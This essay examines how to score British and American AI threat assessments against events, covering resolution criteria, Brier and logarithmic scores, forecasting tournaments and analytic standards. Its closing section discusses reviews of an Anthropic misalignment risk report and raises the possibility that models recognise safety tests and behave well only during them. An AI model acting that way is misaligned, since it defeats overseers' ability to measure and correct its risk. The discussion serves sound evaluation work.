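# Scoring Official AI Threat Assessments Against What Happened

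## What AI threat assessments claim and what checking them requires

A threat assessment is a published judgement, from a government body or a company, about who may cause harm, by what means and how likely it is. Since 2023 British and American officials have published several about artificial intelligence. They have warned that AI will help criminals break into computer networks and hostile states deceive the public, and that it may help someone build a biological weapon. Few publishers later check in public whether their assessments were right.

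A judgement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the computer security arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, shows what such a check involves. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated 7 May 2025, the NCSC wrote that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled hackers would still need to take part.

To score that, a checker needs to know what event would count, and the wording doesn't make this clear. The analysts wrote of the "development" of such attacks, which might mean that somebody builds the tool or uses it on a real victim. "Fully automated" might or might not allow a person to pick the target and start the attack. "Advanced" is the least clear of these terms, and the glossary has entries for "frontier AI" and "vulnerability" but not for "advanced".

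The deadline is also ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027 or until its end, which in early December 2026 leaves either less than four weeks or nearly thirteen months. Journalists have had the same trouble with the phrase "by 2028" in the NCSC's newer forecasts. In November, O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, paraphrased it as within the next two years, which is about ten months later than the strictest reading.

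The probability is more clearly defined. NCSC analysts use a yardstick, an official table that ties each probability word to a range of percentages, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The analysts therefore gave a fully automated attack about a three in ten chance. A single such attack would count against them but wouldn't prove that they had judged badly.

The evidence for checking assessments is also awkward to use, because news reports described three different attacks in 2026 as firsts. In July, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation, an attack that locks a victim's data for ransom. According to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), an AI agent ran it from breach to encryption without human direction. In August, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to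 Chinese hackers* reported an attack that used a tool eight AI models had assembled. In November, Google's threat analysts said Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

These cannot all be the first of the same thing, so the researchers either meant different things by autonomy or did not know of or accept the earlier claims. None of the announcements settles the British judgement either, because "advanced" can be read in more than one way. Otto reported that Google's analysts found the tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Someone who takes "advanced" to mean hard to detect will say that the event has not happened, while someone who takes it to mean breaking into a network and doing damage without human help may well say that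 it has.

The NCSC could have prevented this dispute by setting resolution criteria, a rule written in advance for what evidence will count as the event having happened. Such a rule might require that before 1 January 2028 a government agency, or two unconnected security firms, publish logs showing that an organisation with a working security team was attacked and that no person gave instructions between the choice of target and the theft or destruction of data. People could dispute every clause, but in May 2025 they would have done so without knowing which side each clause would favour, whereas anyone drafting the rule now has read the news from Google.

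An assessment's assumptions can also determine whether its forecasts can be scored. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the January 2024 assessment on which the 2025 one builds, assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" over the following two years. It defined the term as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. A checker who thinks such a breakthrough occurred would have to set aside every forecast in the document, whether right or wrong. The 2025 assessment dropped that assumption and candidly warned that "technical surprise is likely", so a surprise would hardly excuse its missed forecasts.

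The NCSC has since published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. According to O'Sullivan, the agency now expects attackers to use AI mainly to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, and mostly not to leave a whole attack to a machine. If this paraphrase is accurate, the new judgement is about what most attackers will do, while the 2025 one was about whether fully automated attacks would exist at all. A handful of real cases could therefore disprove the older judgement without disproving the newer one.

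### Who writes these documents, and for whom

The NCSC lists sole traders, small and large organisations, the public sector and security professionals as readers of both assessments, and it also wants to inform government policy. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so outsiders cannot see everything a judgement is based on.

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an Annual Threat Assessment for the intelligence agencies as a whole. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists the assessment's readers as the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed services. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues a Homeland Threat Assessment, which covers threats over the next year, according to Industrial Cyber's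 *New DHS threat assessment report sounds alarm on cyber attacks*. The subjects covered change between editions. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the intelligence agencies made AI a major theme of their 2026 assessment but left out disinformation. Anyone tracking their view of AI and disinformation from year to year therefore has nothing to score for 2026.

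AI companies also publish reports, mostly about how people have misused the companies' models. These reports tend to describe what staff have already found and contain fewer forecasts.

Most people hear about an assessment from a minister or a newspaper, and these sometimes change the probability words, so a checker has to work from the original document. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 British assessment, told a conference that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of cyberattacks, which is stronger than the analysts' "almost certainly". Tech Monitor, which reported the speech, weakened another judgement when it wrote that AI tools would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. The analysts had again written "almost certainly".

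### Four kinds of statement

Even in the original, officials mix statements that need quite different treatment. A checker has to sort them before scoring anything.

Some claims in threat assessments describe the present. DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023) said that hostile states "are using AI" to make false information more believable. In 2025, the NCSC wrote that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" for tasks including researching their victims and writing basic malware. Such claims are already true or false when published, and a checker can score them if evidence later comes out, for example in a court case or a company's logs. But describing the present is easier than predicting the future, especially for people with access to secret reports on the subject, so counting these claims as successful predictions would overstate how well agencies predict.

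Dated forecasts are the best material for scoring. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028. This forecast has a deadline, a probability and an event that people could recognise, although somebody must still decide what makes malware "AI-powered".

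A judgement can have a date and a probability and still be too vague to score. In the same review the agency called it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It is unclear how many operations would count as routine, so an adjudicator, the person who decides whether a judgement came true, could probably defend a yes today. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was vaguer still in the speech launching the review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quoted his warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". "Real prospect" does not have the fixed meaning of a yardstick term, and "coming months" has no end date. "Incidents" could mean any of three things that the NCSC counted in the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of attacks,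 337 cases that needed its support, or 80 that it rated nationally significant. If reports double while the serious cases stay flat, the warning could be scored as right or wrong depending on which count is used.

A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. In 2025 the NCSC's analysts wrote that, "assuming a lag, or no change" in defensive measures, there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. If defences improved enough, the forecast should not be scored, so somebody has to judge the condition as well as the outcome. In the autumn of 2026 the British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure, but it is unclear whether a budget announcement ends a "lag". Unless the condition also has resolution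 criteria, an agency can excuse almost any miss by saying the condition was not met, and a critic can reject almost any such excuse.

Finally, some statements claim only that something "could" or "may" happen. In a DHS report of June 2024, officials wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping people plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). An attack would appear to confirm that statement, but no outcome could refute it, because an attack that hasn't happened still may. Such a warning can be sensible to give a government, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

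However, a laboratory can sometimes test a claim that AI "could" do something, if the claim is about the technology's abilities. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026, after an experiment at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* that two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise. This is good evidence that AI can do such things, but the experiment involved no criminal or victim, so it can't show that a dated forecast about real attacks came true.

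The British yardstick gives "realistic possibility" a percentage range, as it does its other terms, so a checker can score statements that use the phrase, even though in ordinary English it would belong with the "could" statements.

### The terms a checker needs

Assessing a forecaster's skill requires a collection of judgements, which can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of events that happened. If analysts call a hundred developments "unlikely", about thirty should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could give a 30 per cent chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones.

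Official assessments can also make discrimination hard to test when most of their judgements are expressed with near certainty. Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly". One of them is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is hard to imagine turning out false. An agency can make many correct judgements of this kind without telling its readers anything they doubted.

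A checker also needs the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a comparable group or period. The NCSC's ransomware forecast for 2028 is an example. Ransomware gangs were attacking British public services well before anyone blamed AI. One attack crippled the council of the Western Isles in November 2023, and a few months later a gang threatened to release three terabytes of data from a Scottish health board. Another serious ransomware attack somewhere in Britain by 2028 is therefore very likely. Any information the forecast adds is in its claim that the malware will be AI-powered, which is also the part with the least history for calculating a base rate.

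Uplift is the extra ability AI gives an attacker. The NCSC's 2024 assessment has a table of expected uplift for three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack. For instance, the analysts expected novices to gain a "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and similar deception, and none in moving from one machine to another inside a network. They gave no unit for uplift, so a checker cannot say how much better at phishing novices would have to become for the forecast to be correct.

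Uplift is hard to define, even for specialists. On 24 November 2026, NCSC staff reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They wrote that the AI agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability" and that none of the weaknesses under attack was new. They also credited the software with "an uplift in capability", because it works faster than people, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. Both statements can be true if uplift includes doing familiar things more cheaply and more often. Measuring it would then require estimating how many of these attacks people would have carried out by hand, which nobody can observe.

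People who want official warnings checked disagree about what to measure. Some would turn every judgement into a probability and score it against what happened, much as meteorologists do with rain forecasts. Others would judge whether the analysts drew sound conclusions from the evidence they had at the time, regardless of the outcome. Others would judge usefulness, and count a warning as good if it led somebody to a better decision, even if the attack never came. And some would measure how much harm AI added to what attackers would have done anyway.

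## The case for scoring assessments as probability forecasts

The case for turning every judgement into a scored forecast comes mainly from researchers who study how well people predict politics and war. They include the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, David Mandel of Canada's defence research agency, and Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. They argue that unless an agency scores its forecasts, neither it nor its readers can find out how good they are.

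Politicians and the press judge intelligence agencies mostly by their latest disaster. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blamed the American agencies for missing the attacks of September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency can respond to such criticism by warning more often after a missed attack or less often after false alarms. Neither change makes its analysts better at telling real threats from imaginary ones, and without scores nobody can see whether they have improved.

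Vague wording protects an agency from this sort of blame. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical example in which analysts write that North Korea will "quite likely" go on making threats but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts in either direction. The analysts could claim to have been right whether North Korea attacked Seoul or reformed its economy. Tetlock and Mellers want forecasts to pass what they call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to say whether the forecast comes true without asking what it means. The British judgement on "advanced" automated attacks fails this test.

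Without scores, agencies also can't tell whether their training works. American analysts learn "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, noted that a 2004 law made the techniques compulsory and that they then spread to other countries, although nobody had shown that they work. Richards Heuer, who devised one of the best known, wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly copy how agencies used the technique. In one later experiment, analysts trained in Heuer's technique broke the rules of probability more often than untrained colleagues. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) noted that working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate. This makes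 sense only if the procedures make analysts more accurate, which an agency can't know without scores.

Readers also don't know whom to believe. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) recounted how Barack Obama asked his advisers in April 2011 for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent and the agency's deputy director about 60 per cent, while teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40 per cent. Obama reportedly said that the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". Although the advisers had used numbers rather than vague words, Obama had no record of how often things happened when each of them said 95 or 60 per cent.

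Scores would also expose exaggeration. An analyst who fears that ministers will overlook a danger may overstate its probability, and an agency or security company may gain money or attention from alarming forecasts. If the dangers then occur less often than forecast, the scores will get worse.

Some practitioners object that world politics is too complicated for probability forecasts. Friedman quotes James Mattis, a former US defence secretary, who wrote that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman answers that if this were strictly true, nobody could say that one policy was more likely to succeed than another, and most policy debate would be pointless. A milder objection is that people can make only coarse distinctions between probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*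 (2017) and found that rounding the forecasts to match the usual probability words made them less accurate.

### How the scores work

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most widely used score in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, N is the number of judgements, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The checker takes the gap between probability and outcome for each judgement, squares it and averages the squares. Perfect forecasts score 0. Someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

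The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

If an analyst gives an event a 30 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, q is 0.7. As with the Brier score, a lower logarithmic score is better. The two scores differ most at the extremes, because the Brier penalty for a single judgement can't exceed 1 while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty, and their average score stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

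Both scores are strictly proper, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines to mean that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. For example, an analyst might privately think that an attack has a 30 per cent chance. If she states a probability of p, her expected Brier score is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which simplifies to (p − 0.3)² + 0.21. This is lowest, at 0.21, when she states 0.30. If she says 0.10 to sound reassuring, or 0.50 to cover herself, it rises to 0.25. Her expected logarithmic score is 0.61 if she says 0.30, 0.76 if she says 0.10 and 0.69 if she says 0.50.

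Simpler scoring methods can reward dishonesty. If the checker averaged the gaps without squaring them, the same analyst would expect a score of 0.42 for her honest answer and a better score, 0.30, for calling the attack impossible.

Here are both scores for five judgements, of which four came true:

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
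| 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.2025 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | | **0.144** | **0.41** |

The Brier score is 0.144, and about two thirds of it comes from the event the analyst gave a 30 per cent chance.

Whether 0.144 is any good depends on how predictable the events were. A skill score deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline:

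Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Four of the five events happened, so the base rate is 80 per cent. Someone who said 80 per cent every time would have scored 0.16. The analyst scored 0.144, so the analyst's skill score is 1 − 0.144/0.16, or 0.10.

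However, nobody could have known the 80 per cent base rate beforehand. It is a harsh baseline because, in hindsight, it was the best single number to repeat for every forecast. Against someone who always said 50 per cent, the same five forecasts have a skill score of 0.42. A checker should therefore choose the baseline in advance, ideally from how often such events happened in earlier years. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

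With enough forecasts, a checker can also find out what an analyst is getting wrong. This means grouping together all the forecasts with the same stated probability and splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n(p − f)²

Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ n(f − b)²

Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

In each group, n is the number of forecasts, p their stated probability and f the share that came true. The base rate across all the groups is b. Suppose an agency makes 100 judgements. It gives 50 of them an 80 per cent chance, and 35 come true. It gives the other 50 a 30 per cent chance, and 15 come true. The calibration error is 0.005, because the agency was overconfident in the first group. Discrimination is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.215. If the agency learned to say 70 per cent where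 it now says 80, its score would improve only to 0.210. It could gain much more by better distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

The breakdown is useless for the five judgements in the table. No group has more than two forecasts, and none contains both an event that happened and one that didn't. The formula therefore gives the analyst the highest possible discrimination, 0.16, even though she rated the event that didn't happen as more likely than one that did.

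### How many judgements it takes

Agencies have sometimes refused to give numbers, arguing that they deal with unique events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, to which probabilities don't apply. Tetlock and Mellers take this excuse more seriously than the others. They accept that a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent, so they propose scoring many judgements together, since the same analysts keep making forecasts even if each event is unique.

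A single outcome is still weak evidence. If one agency gave an attack a 30 per cent chance, another gave it 60 per cent, and the attack happened, a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by two to one. A small set of judgements can also easily mislead. If the event with a 30 per cent chance in the table had not happened, the same forecasts would have had a Brier score of 0.064 and a skill score of 0.73 instead of 0.10.

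A checker can estimate roughly how many judgements are needed to tell a good assessor from a poor one. Suppose that half the events have an 80 per cent chance of happening and half have a 20 per cent chance. The good assessor states these probabilities, and the poor one always says 50 per cent. On each question, the good assessor does better by 0.21 if the likelier outcome occurs and worse by 0.39 if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.24. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the checker needs about (2.8 × 0.24 ÷ 0.09)² judgements, or 56.

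Smaller differences take far more judgements to detect. If the weaker assessor says 70 and 30 per cent, which is slightly too cautious, the number needed rises to about 500. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. A checker needs roughly a thousand judgements to tell whether events that an agency gives a 1 per cent chance really happen 2 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of judgements about AI. One big improvement in the models could make forecasts about phishing, malware and automated attacks all come true together, and they would then provide little more evidence than a single forecast. The NCSC's 2025 assessment has six key judgements, too few for a score on that document alone to show whether its analysts forecast well. A checker would have to combine several editions or also score the less prominent judgements.

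### Forecasting tournaments

The US intelligence agencies have tried scoring forecasts on a scale large enough to avoid this problem. From 2011 to 2015 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), every team answered the same questions, and the criteria for judging them were fixed beforehand. The questions ranged from the price of oil to clashes in the East China Sea, and were worded much more precisely than a typical threat assessment. One was whether China would have a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, defined as at least 20 people infected and five dead.

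The Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to training in probability and some to work in groups. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent for 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. The method beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60 per cent, and the other teams by 40 per cent. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Better ways of combining the forecasts added 35 per cent, partly by pushing the crowd's average further towards 0 or 100.

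The tournament also gave evidence that forecasting is a skill and not just luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions over two years. It used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double those on the 0-to-1 scale. The average forecaster scored 0.30, while giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions, which would be very unlikely if the early results had been luck. Twenty-five questions may still be too few to rank two individual analysts, because averaging over 100 people removes much of the luck.

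Each year the project put its top 2 per cent of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, as it would have if they had only been lucky, even though some experts expected it to. In the second year they beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth. But they also had each other's help and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the title.

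Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reported in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's estimates. The researchers had expected training to work mainly by reducing biases such as overconfidence, and the scores corrected that view. This is a strong argument for keeping score, because Mandel and Tetlock found that intelligence training concentrates on bias and barely addresses noise.

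The British government started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later, The Economist reported in *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 of them took part regularly. They used only public information, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. They competed anonymously, so a junior data scientist could challenge an ambassador, and the site ranked them only by accuracy.

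The published results are less detailed than the American ones. Charlie Edwards, who trains British analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate", but the article gives no scores. It also reports that answers to a question about Mozambique suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity than officials had thought, which later proved true. This may have been useful to the officials, but it is only one outcome.

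In the United States, tournaments had struggled to win funding and acceptance, and the article reported that none was running inside the intelligence agencies in 2021. One explanation is that established analysts fear being shown up, and another is that policymakers want to ask questions such as "what does Russia want?", whose answers nobody can score. Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. IARPA's Steven Rieber suggested breaking a big question into small ones. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, for example, forecasters could estimate how likely it would be to seize an island by a certain date if it were, and how likely if it weren't. Whether China then seized the island would be some evidence of whether it was becoming more aggressive. The Economist judged it too early to say whether this approach would work.

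### The problem of easy questions

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, as advocates of scoring acknowledge. When a study found that Canadian intelligence analysts had forecast remarkably well, *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) replied that a good Brier score is much easier to get when predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes, than in St. Louis, where it changes a lot. A forecaster who always gives the local frequency of rain as the probability will score about 0.05 where it rains one day in twenty and 0.21 where it rains three days in ten.

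Safe judgements are a serious problem when scoring official threat assessments. An agency that gave a hundred of them a 95 per cent chance each, and saw them all come true, would get a Brier score of 0.0025, which is almost perfect. A skill score based on the actual base rate wouldn't help, because if everything happened, the baseline's Brier score is 0 and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

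A checker also can't easily correct for difficulty by asking experts to rate the questions. Experts who know the outcome will tend to think it was easy to foresee, while those who don't have to predict how unpredictable the event is. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of asking whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date. If no clash occurs, the question may look easy, even though one nervous junior officer could have caused one.

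The best remedy is to have several forecasters answer the same questions, as IARPA did. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only in that case. To assess the NCSC fairly, a checker would ask a group of outside forecasters, on the day of publication, how likely its judgements were to prove right. The agency would deserve little credit for being right if the outsiders also said 95 per cent, but a good deal if they said 60 per cent. This has to be done at the time, because nobody can give an untainted forecast once the outcome is known.

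Tetlock and Mellers raise one more difficulty, which outside forecasters can't solve. The Brier score penalizes a missed attack and an equally confident false alarm equally, although the public would judge the missed attack more harshly. They point out that analysts whose only mistake was missing the Third World War should not expect praise. In their 2011 article, they suggested that agencies could offer elected politicians a choice of scores that weight the two kinds of mistake differently. They doubted that politicians would want to choose, since few would want to say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one attack on a city.

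## The case for judging reasoning and usefulness instead of outcomes

Luck as well as reasoning affects whether an assessment turns out right. One adviser told Barack Obama there was a 95 per cent chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad, while a sceptic said 40 per cent. Bin Laden was there, so the first adviser earned a Brier score of 0.0025 for that judgement and the sceptic earned 0.36, where lower is better. The scores don't show who had weighed the evidence better. The sceptic may have spotted real gaps in it that the other adviser overlooked, and the other adviser may have been lucky.

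For this reason, many people in intelligence would rather judge the analysis itself. Others care mostly about what readers did with it, and would praise a warning that led a hospital to fix its computers even if no attacker ever came. Both checks can begin soon after publication, whereas nobody can score the NCSC's 2025 judgements until 2027. They also work on statements that can't be scored at all, such as the DHS warning that AI "may create novel risks".

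People who prefer to judge reasoning also worry that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The British yardstick's range for "unlikely" looks like the probability in a weather forecast, but meteorologists have decades of records, and in May 2025 nobody had a record of fully automated cyberattacks. The finding that rounding makes forecasts less accurate only partly answers this worry, because it comes from tournaments whose organisers chose questions they could settle.

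### Official standards for reasoning

The American rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, for Intelligence Community Directive 203. They grew out of the intelligence failures over September 2001 and Iraq. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU), the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluations of how well analysts express uncertainty, among other things, and ODNI issued the first version of the standards in 2007.

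ICD 203 requires analysts to be objective, independent of politics and timely, and to use all the available intelligence. It also lists nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts should describe their sources and what affects their reliability, including the age of the information and possible deception. They should separate the intelligence from their assumptions, and explain how their judgements would change if an assumption were wrong. They should also assess other plausible explanations, particularly when an improbable event would have serious effects.

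Reviewers can still use these rules where scoring fails. Someone applying ICD 203 to the NCSC's January 2024 assessment would credit the analysts for stating their assumption about transformative AI, then check whether they had told readers which judgements depended on it. A breakthrough might invalidate a forecast about automated attacks but not one about phishing emails.

The directive also tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A reviewer could therefore mark down as too safe the NCSC's near-certain statement that poor security gives attackers more opportunities, even if it proves true.

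Each American agency must review its own work against the standards. ODNI also reviews samples from all the agencies and reports its findings to Congress. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets common standards for government analysts and issues the probability yardstick that the NCSC uses. British analysts can also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability.

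### Confidence and probability

In ICD 203, likelihood refers to the event and confidence to the basis for the judgement. Two analysts might both say that an attack has a 30 per cent chance, one because 30 of 100 comparable cases ended in an attack and the other because three of only ten did. If the next case also ends in an attack, the first analyst's estimate rises to 31 per cent and the second's to 36. The second analyst should have less confidence, because new evidence moves the estimate further.

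The Brier score penalises both analysts equally because it does not measure this difference. But the difference matters to a reader, who might take a cheap precaution after a low-confidence warning and wait for better evidence before paying for an expensive one.

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. A minister reading quickly could take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is almost impossible, when the analysts meant that they had good evidence for a chance of perhaps 30 per cent.

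Confidence ratings can be tested to some extent. If the ratings are meaningful, analysts should revise low-confidence probabilities more than high-confidence ones as evidence arrives, and someone with several editions of an assessment could check whether they did.

### Betts on why failures are inevitable

The best-known argument against judging agencies by their failures comes from the political scientist Richard Betts. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures. The evidence is ambiguous, so careful people can interpret it differently and remain unsure what it means. Agencies introduce reforms after a disaster, but the reforms weaken over time.

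Betts considered the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and devil's advocacy, and judged them either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or "mixed blessings" that create new problems. For example, analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

Betts also put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. An agency's record of disasters therefore partly reflects how leaders responded to its estimates. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, described the paradox that follows from Betts's work, which is that major failures will keep happening even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand. Investigators will find those signals afterwards and be tempted to conclude that competent analysts would have acted on them.

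If Betts is right, we can learn little about the quality of the analysis from one missed attack. Scoring can still be useful, because even if every agency will inevitably fail sometimes, one may miss a tenth of attacks and another half, and only a count of outcomes would reveal the difference. Betts's argument is also a problem for those who favour standards of reasoning, because ICD 203 is a reform that followed a disaster, and it could lose its effect like the others.

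### Reviewing a risk report before any outcome

AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their reasoning about dangers that have not materialised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like a threat assessment, the report consists of separate claims with probability words attached, though misalignment is a different danger from people misusing AI.

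One of the report's claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four other claims, on matters such as experience with earlier models and tests of current ones, but in each it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer can ask whether these together justify "very unlikely", which depends on whether the same mistake could affect several of them. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each of two tests divides the odds of misalignment by three. If the tests are independent, the probability falls to 25 per cent after the first and 10 per cent after the second. If a model can recognise both tests and behave well in them, the second adds little and the reader should stay near 25 per cent. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more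 often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

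If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the rating may no longer hold when the company trains a more capable model. If it is low because the safeguards work, the rating is more likely to last. A Brier score can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that nothing terrible will happen this year.

In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which put the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development at "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after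 the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So although METR set out to judge the reasoning, it used what had happened since to decide whether the conclusion was true.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company for access. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw much more for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

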